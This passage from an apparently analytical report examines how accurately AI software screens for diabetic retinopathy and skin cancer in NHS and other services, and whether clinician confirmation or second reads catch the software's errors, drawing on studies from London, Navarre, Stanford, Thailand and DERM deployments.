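Sensitivity for the more severe grades typically varied by less than two percentage points between ethnic groups. Differences were larger for referable disease as a whole, mainly because of the milder cases with maculopathy. DRISTi flagged 91.0% of referable cases in White patients and 83.9% in Black patients, and Retmarker had a similar gap. EyeArt, EyeCheckup and NEC did as well as or better than the human graders in every ethnic group.

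False flag rates also differed between Black and White patients, and which group had the higher rate depended on the product. Among people without referable disease, EyeArt flagged 48.1% of Black patients and 35.8% of White patients, while DRISTi flagged 37.8% of Black patients and 54.4% of White patients. Switching products could therefore change which patients face unnecessary checks.

Both the software and human graders performed worse on older patients. MONA's sensitivity for referable disease fell from 90.2% in people under 30 to 76.2% in those aged 75 and over. EyeArt's fell only from 99.2% to 97.5%, but it wrongly flagged 56.2% of the oldest patients who had no referable disease. Primary graders at two London programmes recognised 99.4% of active proliferative cases as referable in the youngest group and 91.7% in the oldest. Cataracts and small pupils are the likely cause. They obscure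 the same photographs for every reader, so they are also a likely source of the shared errors described in the previous section.

#### Evidence from other studies

The UK committee's March 2026 review combined the London results with six other studies, from Scotland, Denmark, Germany, the Czech Republic and the United States. Together, the studies included 25 comparisons between software and human graders. In 16 of these, the software's sensitivity was similar to or higher than the humans'. Among those 16, the software's specificity was lower in ten and similar or higher in three. For the other three, the London study did not report the human graders' specificity.

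"Similar" here means the margins of error overlapped, which is more likely in a small study. One comparison, from Stanford, included only 22 patients with disease in the software group.

The three results in which software matched or outperformed people on both sensitivity and specificity need careful interpretation. In the Danish test of RetinaLyze, the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the data. An unnamed system in an American study matched graders whose own sensitivity for any retinopathy was only 82.2%. The Czech system Aireen outperformed retina specialists, with a sensitivity of 92.1% against 82.9% and a specificity of 90.7% against 81.2%. However, the analysis excluded 119 patients with ungradable images, and one author had received fees from a company selling such software.

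Results differ between studies partly because the thresholds differ. In Poschkamp and colleagues' German study (2025), which the review includes, RetCAD had a sensitivity of 70.4% and a specificity of 93.9% at its manufacturer's threshold. At a lower threshold, sensitivity rose to 93.6% and specificity fell to 69.1%. A buyer therefore needs to know the threshold as well as the product to estimate how many patients it will miss.

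### Poor photographs and difficult eyes

The London programme dilates every patient's pupils and takes at least two photographs of each eye. Many clinics do less than this. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a system called EVisionAI at township health centres in a rural Chinese county (*Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions*). The 1,748 people who completed screening had an average age of 67. Doctors dilated their pupils only when it was safe, because dilation can trigger acute glaucoma in some eyes.

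Overall, the software detected 90.6% of eyes with any retinopathy and 97.5% of those with sight-threatening disease, with a specificity of about 99%. It detected any retinopathy in 91.4% of affected eyes with dilated pupils and 87.4% of those without. The margins of error overlap, and the eyes that doctors left undilated differed in other ways, so dilation may not explain the whole gap.

Cloudy images had a larger effect. Sensitivity fell to 81.0% where the area around the optic disc was least clear, compared with 87.5% where the macula was least clear. If other software behaves the same way, checking only the macula-centred photograph, as Navarre does, would overlook some of the images in which the software is most likely to miss disease.

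Some eyes are hard to assess even in a sharp photograph. In a tessellated fundus, the deeper blood vessels show through the retina and can disguise small lesions. The software detected early retinopathy in only 17 of 28 eyes with severe tessellation, compared with 289 of 362 others. It missed very few eyes with sight-threatening disease, and all the eyes it missed had severe degeneration of the vitreous, the gel that fills the eye. The degenerated gel hid haemorrhages or looked like deposits on the retina.

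The AI missed more disease in difficult eyes but raised few extra false alarms, as specificity barely changed in any of these groups. A clinician who reviewed only flagged cases would therefore not notice the problem. These results came after Xue and colleagues had excluded the worst 3% of images in a quality check. They recommend that an ophthalmologist examine patients who have several of these problems, especially severe vitreous degeneration.

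A stricter quality check would catch more of these patients but could also increase referrals. Poschkamp and colleagues also photographed their patients without dilation. IDx-DR could not analyse the images of 438 of 1,618 patients (27%), and an ophthalmologist could not read those of 401. RetCAD returned a result for all 1,618, including the patients whose photographs the ophthalmologist could not read. Under Navarre's rule, a service using IDx-DR on such images would have to refer more than a quarter of its patients, while one using RetCAD would refer none for image quality alone. The comparison of 21 algorithms found that products differ just as much on handheld-camera photographs.

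Software that does not reject poor images can give an all-clear based on unreadable photographs. In the London data, human graders gave 5,622 visits a final grade of ungradable. Counting these visits as cases the software should have flagged lowers EyeArt's sensitivity only slightly, from 98.2% to 97.8%, but lowers MONA's from 84.2% to 75.2%. These figures imply that EyeArt flagged about 96% of the ungradable visits and MONA little more than a third. If MONA had been the first reader, about 3,500 of these visits would have ended in an all-clear, except for any that the random 10% check caught.

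Image quality can also change the workload from year to year. In Navarre, the share of patients with ungradable photographs rose from 12.2% in 2019 to 20.9% in 2021, then fell to 7% in 2023. The share with signs of referable disease stayed between 11.6% and 17.2% throughout the programme. Mostly because of the photographs, the system proposed referring 35% of patients in 2021 and 18% in 2023, although GPs did not refer more patients in the years with more ungradable photographs. A service that plans its clinicians' time around the expected amount of disease could therefore underestimate the workload when many photographs are poor.

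### The decision in the UK

The UK committee's review supports a trial of systems that match human graders' sensitivity and perform evenly across ethnic and age groups. In the London study, EyeArt, EyeCheckup and NEC met both criteria, and they flagged between 48.5% and 73.5% of visits. The review suggests that these systems may be better suited to the filter role than to replacing the primary grader because they raise many false alarms.

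No study in the review had tested the full pathway proposed for England, in which software grades first and secondary and arbitration graders follow, and compared its final grades with those of the present service. There was also little evidence on how secondary graders respond when software sends them many more healthy eyes. The review recommends measuring both in the trial, and suggests temporarily checking more than 10% of cleared cases. It also calls for continued monitoring, because companies regularly update their software, which can change its accuracy.

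The UK National Screening Committee invited comments on these findings until 3 August 2026 (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). It does not appear to have published a new recommendation since. Its existing advice is against adding automated grading to the UK's eye screening programmes, although Scotland has used it for 15 years.

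## Has confirmation kept errors from eye patients?

The fullest evidence on a confirmation step in routine eye screening comes from Navarre, where a GP can overturn any of the model's results. The GPs stopped about half of the model's proposed referrals. An ophthalmologist reviewed a sample of these and found that nearly all the patients did need a referral. The GPs also found very few patients whom the model had missed. Specialists reading the photographs were also less sensitive than the model in studies from California and Thailand. No study has shown whether a clinician's check protects patients' sight.

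### Before and after in Navarre

The Navarre programme began in 2015 and photographs the eyes of people with type 2 diabetes once a year. Four specially trained GPs read the photographs and refer patients to an ophthalmologist, who decides from the images and medical records whether to examine them in person. Since July 2020, the GPs have seen the model's result before assessing the photographs. If a GP accepts the result, the software writes the clinical report automatically, so accepting it takes less work than disagreeing.

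*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* compares 19,828 patients screened before the change with 22,962 screened after it. Because screening is annual, many people appear more than once. The developers ran the older photographs through the model to see what it would have proposed, but managed this for only 81% of the earlier cases.

The GPs agreed with the model more once they could see its results. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, rose from 0.2 in 2019 to 0.48 in 2023. The programme also sent a larger share of screened patients for an eye examination, an average of 3.08% in 2018 and 2019 and 4.65% in 2022 and 2023. The GPs' referral rate fell by 13.3% between those two periods, so a larger share of their referrals led to an examination.

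The model may not be responsible for all of the improvement. The study had no comparison group, and its baseline years came at the end of a long decline in the examination rate, to 2.58%. Some decline is normal in a young programme, because patients who need an examination leave it and those who remain are healthier. The pandemic disrupted care between the two periods, and the ophthalmologists may have changed their criteria for examining people. The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers add that the researchers did not test the change statistically.

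Even if the model did cause the improvement, that would show only that it helped the GPs find disease. The cases in which the GPs overturned the model's results would show whether they corrected its errors.

### The referrals that GPs overturned

After July 2020, the GPs accepted 98.1% of the model's all-clears but only 49.3% of its flags. That works out at roughly 3,100 overturned flags. The four GPs behaved very differently:

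| | Patients read | Flags accepted | All-clears accepted | Patients referred | Patients sent for examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP 1 | 10,543 | 23.4% | 99.9% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| GP 2 | 6,902 | 61.2% | 98.0% | 16.7% | 8.8% |
| GP 3 | 5,089 | 86.6% | 94.6% | 29.2% | 13.3% |
| GP 4 | 428 | 29.1% | 98.5% | 11.7% | 6.1% |

The GPs read random cases from the same population, so the differences between them should reflect the GPs and not their patients. GP 1 read almost half of all cases and rejected three in four flags. If GP 1's patients had gone on to an examination as often as GP 3's, about 1,000 more people would have had one. This estimate is rough because the GPs' individual examination rates average 7.5%, which is too high to be consistent with the programme's yearly rates, and because the GPs may not have read equal shares in each year.

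Overturning a flag is a mistake only if the patient needed a referral. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* reports that GPs overturned flags for 1,718 of the 9,090 patients screened in 2020 and 2021. GPs had graded the retinopathy as mild in 573 of the 1,718. The developers randomly selected 328 of those 573 for review by an ophthalmologist who did not know the earlier results. The ophthalmologist judged that 306 of them, or 93%, needed a referral. If the sample is typical of the 573, the GPs wrongly withheld referrals from about 530 of them.

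The 93% does not apply to the other 1,145 overturned flags. The developers chose mild cases because they expected these to be the most difficult, and in all of them the GP had already seen some disease. In most of the others, the GP presumably saw no retinopathy or could read a photograph that the model had rejected. The model rejected an unusually large number of photographs in those two years, and the GPs lowered their standards for image quality to cope. The study doesn't show how often they were right to do so, or how many of the 306 patients needed a referral for disease and how many for a poor photograph.

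The verdict also depends on one ophthalmologist, and specialists differ in how readily they refer. Of the three ophthalmologists who labelled eyes for the model's pre-launch test, the most cautious referred 10% of the eyes that were non-referable under the reference verdict, and the least cautious referred under 2%. Even the most cautious would not reach 93% by over-referring ordinary healthy eyes. But a cautious specialist could make the GPs look worse than they were if the eyes were borderline.

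Not every referable patient goes on to an examination. For every 100 patients whose photographs they read, GP 3 referred about 23 more than GP 1, and 9 or 10 more went on to an examination. At that rate, about four in ten of the withheld referrals would have led to an examination. The other patients would have returned for new photographs the following year, as they did without a referral.

The GPs' decisions spared the ophthalmologists a lot of work. If the GPs had passed on every flagged case, the ophthalmologists would have received 1.84 times as many cases.

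Scotland's readers did much better than the Navarre GPs, cancelling only one correct flag in the study described earlier. But they did not have to separate mild from referable cases, which is where the GPs made their errors. Scotland also has several levels of readers, whereas a GP in Navarre can cancel a referral alone.

### The misses that GPs caught

The GPs could also refer patients whom the model had cleared, and the developers report 180 such referrals. An ophthalmologist later graded the photographs and found no retinopathy in 150, mild disease in 12 and moderate disease in 2. One was graded severe, but an ophthalmologist who looked again found no signs of retinopathy, and the developers attributed the grade to a data error. The remaining photographs were ungradable.

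The paper lists 29 ungradable cases, which brings the total to 194 instead of 180. A count of 15 would give 180. The GPs' acceptance rates also imply that they overturned about 320 all-clears, which agrees with the total number of patients they referred, so the analysis may have left out about 140 cases.

According to the published figures, the GPs reviewed about 16,800 cases the AI had cleared and caught two patients with referable retinopathy, plus perhaps 15 whose photographs were too poor to justify an all-clear. Most of their other referrals were false alarms for diabetic retinopathy, although they may have referred some patients for a different eye problem.

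The developers conclude that the model could safely do the first reading alone, because the GPs found no case of sight-threatening retinopathy that it had missed. But this reasoning holds only if the GPs could find such cases. In a comparison using their decisions from 2019, before they had the model, the GPs had referred only about 13 of 30 patients whom a majority of three ophthalmologists considered referable. The model flagged 28 of the 30.

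The hospital had estimated that 7% of eyes were referable. If the same share of the 22,962 patients needed a referral, that is about 1,600 people. The model missed 7.5% of referable eyes in its test before launch. At that rate, a rough estimate is that it missed about 120 of these patients, or between 60 and 190 given the test's margin of error. GPs would have found about 50 of the 120 if they had recognised 43%, as in the 2019 comparison, but they appear to have found fewer than 20.

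There are several possible reasons. The model may have missed fewer patients in practice than in the test. The patients it missed may also have been hard for the GPs to spot. Or the GPs may have looked less carefully once the model had cleared a patient. GP 1, who reviewed nearly half of the patients, overturned only one all-clear in a thousand, or about eight in three and a half years.

About 16,500 patients received an all-clear from both the model and the GP. No specialist looked at their photographs as part of the study, so its results omit any disease these patients had. Later screening rounds would probably reveal some of it, but the developers did not report following these patients from year to year.

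The Korean study, *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, could count some of these hidden losses because its specialists had also read the photographs that the model cleared. If they had seen only the flagged ones, each of the three would have missed 15 diseased images that they had correctly identified, out of 436 to 482. But two of them would have raised about 20 fewer false alarms each; the third had raised none. In a real service of this kind, nobody would open those 15 images, so the specialists' records would show no errors. The analysis excluded ungradable images and images on which the other two specialists disagreed, so losses in routine use could differ.

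### The Stanford result

A 2023 study from Stanford University appears to show that a specialist can remove almost all of a model's false alarms without missing anyone who has the disease. *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, by Dow, Khan and colleagues, describes a screening programme at seven clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. Retina specialists read the photographs remotely for 18 months, then the clinics used the model IDx-DR for 12 months. The clinics did not dilate patients' pupils.

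Some patients later had an in-person examination by a retina specialist, which served as the reference standard. Among 80 examined patients with a model result, the model had flagged 21 of the 22 with referable disease (95.5% sensitivity) and cleared 35 of the 58 without it (60.3% specificity). Two retina specialists also read photographs from an overlapping group of 122 examined patients, and a third settled disagreements. These readings had a sensitivity of 69.5% and a specificity of 96.9%.

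Dow and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if a specialist had reviewed every flagged case and could cancel the flag. Sensitivity stayed at 95.5% and specificity rose to 98.2%. For this result, the specialist must have kept all 21 true flags and cancelled all but one of the false ones. Patients in the programme did not have their flags reviewed in this way.

The result is surprising because readers who miss 30% of cases should also dismiss some true flags. Dow and colleagues describe five patients whom the consensus readers had cleared but the model flagged, and the examination confirmed those flags. If the same readers had reviewed the flags, the pathway would have found only 16 of the 22 patients (72.7%).

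However, the simulation used the readings of a single specialist, the most experienced one, instead of the consensus readings. This specialist may have been better at spotting faint disease, but that explains only part of the discrepancy. Dow and colleagues also report that the consensus changed this specialist's diagnosis in only 2 of the 80 cases. To keep all 21 true flags, the specialist would have had to disagree with the consensus about at least the five patients above. With two disagreements, the specialist could have kept at most 18, for a sensitivity of 81.8%.

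The percentages for the combined pathway also fit 77 or 78 patients better than 80, so a few cases may be missing from the calculation. Because the published figures do not resolve the contradiction, they are poor evidence that a specialist can review flags without any loss of sensitivity.

#### Uncertain cases and unexamined patients

The five disputed patients had subtle disease. Four had only microaneurysms or small haemorrhages, and the fifth had exudates, which are deposits leaked from damaged blood vessels. Specialists often disagree about such eyes. Human readings of the same patient agreed well when the model and the examination gave the same answer (kappa 0.71), but hardly at all when the two differed (0.06).

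Even the in-person examination was sometimes wrong. Dow and colleagues later found an obvious haemorrhage in the photographs of two patients whom both the examination and the consensus readers had cleared. The calculation counts the model's flags for these patients as false alarms, so it would count a specialist's decision to dismiss those flags as correct.

The model's reported sensitivity of 95.5% is probably too high as well. Most of the examined patients came because the model had flagged them or could not grade their photographs. Only 36 of the roughly 630 patients it cleared had an examination that counted towards the estimate of its accuracy, and one of them had referable disease. If one in 36 of all the cleared patients had it, and the examined patients with flags were typical of everyone flagged, the model's sensitivity would be about 80%. One missed patient is far too few for a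 reliable estimate, but the calculation shows how much the 95.5% depends on people who never had an examination.

The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers rated the comparison between the model and the specialists at high risk of bias in all four areas they assessed. One of the study's authors also held stock in the company that makes IDx-DR.

#### Ungradable images

A specialist could also review the images that the model was unable to grade. In the Stanford programme, this happened at 36.5% of screening visits. One experienced specialist could read 88.1% of the ungraded images, although a consensus of specialists considered only 77.7% readable. Specialist review could spare many patients an unnecessary trip to an eye clinic.

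It also risks missing disease, because a specialist who clears one of these patients cancels the examination they would otherwise have had. The Stanford readers missed about three in ten cases of referable disease overall, so some of the patients they cleared may have had it. Patients whose images neither the model nor the specialist could grade still needed an examination. Doctors managed to assess 35 eyes in this group, and three had referable disease.

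### When the model is more sensitive than the clinician

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) studied a model working in Thailand's national screening programme. The study included 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The model gave its result and referral advice immediately. As a safety measure, regional retina specialists also read every image to check the model's results. Google and a Bangkok hospital funded the study.

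The model detected 91.4% of vision-threatening retinopathy, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked its results. Specificity was almost identical, at 95.4% for the model and 95.5% for the specialists. A separate group of retina specialists set the reference standard.

These figures describe the model and the specialists separately. The effect of combining them depends on what the specialists are allowed to change. If they could only cancel referrals, the pathway's sensitivity would be between 76.2% and 84.8%, based on the limits given earlier, which is lower than the model's own. If they could only add referrals, sensitivity would be at least 91.4%.

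Thailand's results were not unusual. The table compares models with people who read the same kind of photographs. The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers calculated the German figures from Poschkamp and colleagues' study.

| Place | Readers | Readers' sensitivity | Model's sensitivity | Readers' specificity | Model's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navarre | Trained GPs | 43.2% | 93.6% | 94.4% | 91.3% |
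| Stanford | Retina specialists, by consensus | 69.5% | 95.5% | 96.9% | 60.3% |
| Germany | Ophthalmologists | 78.2% | 90.2% | 99.4% | 83.0% |
| Thailand | Retina specialists | 84.8% | 91.4% | 95.5% | 95.4% |

In all four places, the readers missed more disease than the model. They also raised fewer false alarms, although in Thailand the difference was negligible. The rows are not directly comparable. The Thai figures cover only vision-threatening disease, and the Navarre and Stanford sensitivities for human readers are based on only 30 and 23 patients. At Stanford and in Germany, the reference standard was an examination of the eye, which can reveal disease that a photograph doesn't show.

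Graders in large, established programmes may do better. London's primary graders were more sensitive than five of the eight systems that Rudnicka and colleagues tested, although the reference standard favoured the graders. Graders like these would probably dismiss fewer correct flags than the Navarre GPs would.

### Missing evidence on final grades and sight

The accuracy figures above measure how often a reader judged an image correctly, not whether patients received treatment in time or kept their sight. The UK National Screening Committee asks for evidence from high-quality randomised trials that a screening programme reduces illness or death. Its March 2026 review found no relevant trial from the UK or similar countries that compared software-led grading with fully human grading, and concluded that the services had not met this requirement.

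The reviewers did find four studies that compared services before and after introducing software. Three were American and mainly measured how many people had their eyes screened. At Johns Hopkins clinics, for example, the share of diabetic patients who had their annual eye test rose by 7.6 percentage points more at sites that adopted the software than at other sites. The Stanford study also measured how many referred patients attended a follow-up appointment. No clinician reviewed the software's flags before referral in any of the three American studies, so they cannot show whether a confirmation step catches errors.

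The fourth study, the Navarre study, did have such a step. It measured how many patients went on to an examination, but its developers acknowledge that they could not tell whether patients' eye health improved. They suggest a randomised trial to find out.

No study in the review compared final grades under the pathway proposed for England with those under the present service, and none measured vision loss or quality of life. The previous UK review, in 2021, also found no good studies comparing patients' outcomes. It warned that large prospective trials might not be feasible and suggested looking for other study designs.

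Comparing final grades would be more practical than measuring vision loss. Researchers could send the same photographs through both versions of the service and ask experts to judge the cases where the results differ. They would also need to check some of the patients whom both versions cleared, or, like the Navarre study, they could miss disease in patients who were cleared. A trial measuring vision loss would have to follow a very large number of people for years, because the next screening can catch many missed cases in time.

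The London comparison counted patients whom the software cleared but who later needed an urgent hospital referral. This count is the closest the English evidence comes to a patient outcome. The comparison tested the software alone, so it does not show how many of those patients a human check would have caught.

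## How does it work for suspected skin cancer, and what has the second read caught?

The second read in the NHS skin cancer pathway can find disease that the model has missed, which the clinician's check in most eye services that use software cannot do. In a government-commissioned evaluation, dermatologists re-read about 2,100 cases the model had cleared and found seven cancers. Nobody knows how many they overlooked, because patients cleared by both the model and the dermatologist did not have a biopsy.

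### From the GP to a result

GPs readily refer patients to the urgent pathway, partly because they have little dermatology training and many lack a dermatoscope, the lighted magnifying lens that specialists use. Only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, according to *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026), a Health Technology Assessment for NICE.

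*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) describes the next steps at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk. A clinical photographer or healthcare assistant records the patient's history and photographs each lesion with a smartphone through a dermoscopic lens. The same person checks whether the model, DERM, can assess the lesion. DERM is not approved for patients under 18, open ulcers, lesions wider than the 15 mm lens, or lesions obscured by hair, tattoos or scars. It is also not approved for lesions on the palms, soles or genitals, or under the nails. Patients with excluded lesions go to a hospital dermatologist without a DERM result.

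DERM assigns each lesion to one of seven classes:

- melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma or basal cell carcinoma, which are cancers
- intraepidermal carcinoma, also called Bowen's disease, in which abnormal cells have not grown beyond the top layer of skin
- actinic keratosis, a scaly patch of sun damage that occasionally becomes cancer
- atypical naevus, an unusual-looking mole
- benign

The label is the most serious class whose score crosses its threshold, even if another class is more likely. A lesion that is probably a harmless wart-like growth is still labelled "melanoma" if its melanoma score is high enough.

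This rule makes the label a cautious guide to who needs a specialist but a poor guide to the diagnosis. In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed for a Greater Manchester NHS trust. Among the 318 lesions that were biopsied without an earlier remote review, DERM's label matched the exact diagnosis in 28.6%, compared with 61.6% for the dermatologist who saw the patient.

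Any label other than "benign" counts as a flag. A hospital dermatologist then reviews the photographs and chooses between discharge, follow-up, and biopsy or surgery. In Greater Manchester, flagged patients instead went straight to an in-person appointment.

At Birmingham and West Suffolk, cases in which DERM labelled every lesion "benign" went to the second read. A consultant dermatologist working with DERM's maker, Skin Analytics, reviewed each one within 48 hours. The reviewer saw the patient's history and the smartphone photographs, but not the extra pictures taken of some patients with a better camera. If the reviewer overturned the result, the case went to a hospital dermatologist, who could see those pictures.

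### What the second read can and cannot rescue

A second read of cleared cases follows the OR rule, so it can only increase the number of cancers that reach the hospital dermatologist. But that dermatologist can still discharge the patient. The sensitivity of the whole pathway is therefore:

pathway sensitivity = (model's sensitivity + model's miss rate × share of misses the second reader finds) × share of cancers the hospital dermatologist keeps

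Suppose DERM flags 96 of every 100 cancers and the second reader finds two of the other four. If the hospital dermatologist then correctly identifies 97% of those 98 cancers, about 95 patients get treatment. The hospital review misses about three cancers, more than the two that DERM and the second reader both missed.

The shares in this example are invented because nobody has measured them all. Walton and colleagues found that the accuracy of the full pathway is largely unknown, with or without DERM, because patients had no further tests once a dermatologist discharged them. A study in Leicestershire recorded what happened to lesions after the second read, but the published assessment omits the figures because they are confidential.

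### What the second read has caught

The Department of Health and Social Care commissioned the main evaluation, which covered 9,649 patients at four NHS sites. According to NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, second readers overturned 754 (36%) of the model's proposed discharges. Hospital dermatologists later discharged 307 of those patients. Seven of the 754 had cancer, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinoma, which rarely spreads.

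If the 754 overturned results are 36% of the total, the dermatologists read about 2,100 cases that the AI had cleared. They found about one cancer for every 300 reads, or one for every 108 results they overturned. Yields in two other studies were very different. Some Birmingham patients may be in both the government evaluation and Thomas and colleagues' study.

| Where | Cleared cases read | Overturned | Cancers found | Reads per cancer |
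|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four NHS sites, 2022–23 | About 2,100 | 754 (36%) | 7 | 300 |
| Birmingham and West Suffolk, DERM version A | 1,561 | 583 (37%) | 12 | 130 |
| Birmingham and West Suffolk, DERM version B | 1,783 | 734 (41%) | 0 | None found |
| Greater Manchester, 2024–25 | 311 | 80 (26%) | 4 | 78 |

Skin Analytics replaced version A of DERM with version B in April 2022 to reduce false alarms. The share of benign lesions that DERM correctly cleared rose from 41–49% to 70–73%, depending on the hospital. The second read had found cancers under version A but found none in 1,783 reads under version B, which suggests that the new version missed fewer. However, the true rate of missed cancers could be as high as about one in 600 reads, and some patients were still waiting for a final diagnosis.

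In Greater Manchester, the second read found one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas. The yield there appears to be four times that in the government evaluation, but both figures are uncertain. Allowing for chance, the yield could be anywhere from one cancer in 30 reads to one in 280 in Greater Manchester, and from one in 145 to one in 745 in the government evaluation. The patients may also have differed, as may DERM's settings, which Skin Analytics can adjust to suit each trust's attitude to risk.

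#### Why second readers overturn so many results

The second readers overturned between a quarter and two-fifths of the results they checked. In the invented example earlier, the clinician referred only 1% of the healthy people whom the model had correctly cleared. NIHR ARC KSS calls the real second readers "risk averse". They had limited photographs, and sending a patient for another opinion is less dangerous than missing a melanoma.

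A count of cancers leaves out part of what the second read achieves, because it can be right to overturn a benign result even if the patient doesn't have cancer. According to Thomas and colleagues' figures, version B labelled 123 of 770 precancerous or atypical lesions (16%) as benign, and some of these patients needed treatment or follow-up. Version A had made this mistake less often, so the update reduced false alarms partly by labelling more of these lesions as benign.

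In the government evaluation, hospital dermatologists discharged 307 patients, about 40% of the overturned cases. For these patients, the second read delayed the all-clear and took up two specialists' time.

### Could the second read have missed cancers?

The yield counts only the cancers that the second reader suspected and the hospital then confirmed. In the government evaluation, the model and the second reader both cleared about 1,340 patients. The evaluators checked whether patients came back with cancer within six months and found no evidence of a wrong discharge. Thomas and colleagues also found no patients who returned with cancer in a lesion that version A or B had assessed and the service had discharged.

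This is weak reassurance because a basal cell carcinoma can grow for a long time before it causes serious damage. Patients who have been told that a lesion is harmless may also wait before asking again, and some may go to a different hospital.

If one in 300 of those 1,340 patients had cancer (four or five people), the second read would have caught about 60% of the model's misses. If one in 100 did, it would have caught only about a third. A six-month check for returning patients might not distinguish between these cases.

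The evaluation was also too small to measure how often the second read prevents the worst error, a missed melanoma. If the second reader found one melanoma in every 2,000 cleared cases, there would be about a one-in-three chance of finding none in 2,100 reads. One such miss could be fatal, because five-year survival falls from almost 100% at the earliest stage to 30% at the most advanced, according to Walton and colleagues.

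Researchers disagree about whether these small numbers justify removing the second read. Thomas and colleagues, who include Skin Analytics employees, think the evidence is strong enough, while Earnshaw and colleagues think removal may be premature. Chelsea and Westminster, one of the four sites in the government evaluation, now discharges patients with benign labels without any clinical review, according to Skin Analytics' *Winners HSJ Partnership Awards 2025*.

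### How accurate is DERM?

A second read can add less when DERM misses fewer cancers. Walton and colleagues calculated DERM's accuracy from company data on lesions assessed in Birmingham and at Chelsea and Westminster between April 2022 and September 2023. DERM detected 96.1% of cancers, with a specificity of 65.4%. Its sensitivity for melanoma was close to 95%, even when only the label "melanoma" counted as correct.

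These figures apply only to lesions the model can assess. The studies in the review that reported exclusions left out 15.6% to 27.4% of otherwise eligible patients. Many of the excluded lesions were hard to photograph or in awkward places, and Walton and colleagues think leaving them out probably improved DERM's results. Excluded patients still saw a dermatologist, so the exclusions limit how much work DERM can save more than they endanger patients.

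#### Lesions without a biopsy

A biopsy is the best evidence of whether a lesion is cancer, but doctors can't justify cutting out every mole that looks harmless, so most benign lesions in these studies were classified by a dermatologist's opinion alone. If DERM and the dermatologist both mistook a cancer for a benign lesion, the study would count DERM's answer as correct, making DERM look more sensitive than it is. Cino and colleagues' experiment suggests that such shared errors are plausible.

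The dermatologists who made the final diagnosis could see DERM's result. Thomas and colleagues argue that this probably caused little bias because doctors are generally sceptical of AI. Walton and colleagues rated the reference standard at low risk of bias in two of the three accuracy studies, because experts had agreed on the diagnosis and followed patients up for long enough, but they warn that some lesions recorded as benign may have been malignant.

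Earnshaw and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only lesions that had a biopsy. Across 353 lesions, they found a sensitivity of 95.3% and a specificity of 21%. The specificity is much lower than Walton and colleagues' 65.4% because dermatologists biopsy the lesions that look most suspicious, and the harmless ones among them are unusually hard to tell from cancer. The sensitivity, however, may be overstated because it leaves out any cancer that looked too harmless to biopsy.

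A newer study of a version called DERM+ has the same limitation. Its patients had at least one lesion that doctors had already chosen for biopsy, according to HealthDay's *AAD* (2026), a news report from a dermatology conference. Dermsquared's *AAD* (2026) reports sensitivities of 93.7% for melanoma, 100% for squamous cell carcinoma and 99.2% for basal cell carcinoma.

#### Missed melanomas

In Thomas and colleagues' study, version B labelled all 76 melanomas correctly, but a model that detects 97% of melanomas would have about a one-in-ten chance of doing the same. Skin Analytics' later monitoring covered 1,889 melanomas between December 2023 and November 2025. *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* reports a sensitivity of 97% for these melanomas, and 98% for the 1,041 that were invasive.

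These percentages imply that DERM missed about 57 melanomas, about 21 of them invasive. Not all of these patients may have been sent home. Thomas and colleagues counted a melanoma labelled "squamous cell carcinoma" as a miss, even though the patient stayed on the urgent pathway. If the company counts the same way, the number labelled benign would be lower.

NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), written by the consultancy Edge Health, uses negative predictive value instead. It reports 99.8% for DERM in ruling out melanoma and 98.9% for dermatologists who examined patients in person. The comparison suggests that DERM is at least as safe, although the two figures come from different patients. Both figures are also high partly because few lesions are melanomas. Only 835 of the 33,693 lesions in the DERM data were, so clearing every lesion would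 have given 97.5%.

#### What would happen without a dermatologist

Walton and colleagues also estimated the effect of using DERM without a clinician's review. About half of lesions would not be referred, and just under 1% of all lesions would be missed cancers. Most of those would be basal cell carcinomas, but 0.2% of all lesions would be missed melanomas or squamous cell carcinomas.

This implies that about one in 65 of the lesions sent home would need a referral, far more than the one in 300 that the second read found. Part of the gap is probably because the estimate counts patients with actinic keratosis or an atypical naevus as not needing a referral, whereas the NHS pathway sends people with those labels to a dermatologist.

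DERM labelled the lesions of three patients in Greater Manchester as actinic keratosis, but one had an invasive melanoma and two had basal cell carcinomas. All three got appointments because of that label, but a service that gave actinic keratosis low priority could have delayed their diagnosis. A second read of the cases cleared as benign would not have helped, because theirs were not among them.

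### How do other tools compare?

Reported sensitivities for several other models are as high as DERM's or higher. MetaOptima's DermDx found 296 of 298 cancers among 1,024 lesions from an NHS pathway, according to the company's summary, *Can AI help skin cancer pathways maintain high sensitivity* (DermEngine, 2026). DermDx classified 26.7% of the lesions as low risk. If the two missed cancers were in that group, a second reader would have had to check about 137 low-risk lesions to find each one.

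However, 29% of the lesions in this study were cancers, compared with about 6% of ordinary urgent referrals. Among ordinary referrals, DermDx would probably have cleared a larger share of lesions, and a second reader would have had to check more lesions to find each missed cancer.

Another model combines photographs with information about the patient. *Advancing skin cancer detection through deep learning and fusion of patient metadata* reports 98.75% sensitivity at 80.37% specificity. The paper compares this with a figure from earlier reviews, which found 96% sensitivity at a similar specificity for doctors using dermoscopy in person. The model and the doctors judged different patients, so the comparison can't show which would do better in the same clinic.

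Such weaknesses are common in this field. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review from October 2026, notes that only 3 of 53 studies in an earlier meta-analysis were prospective, meaning researchers recruited patients first and then tested the model. The other studies mostly show how a model performs on existing pictures.

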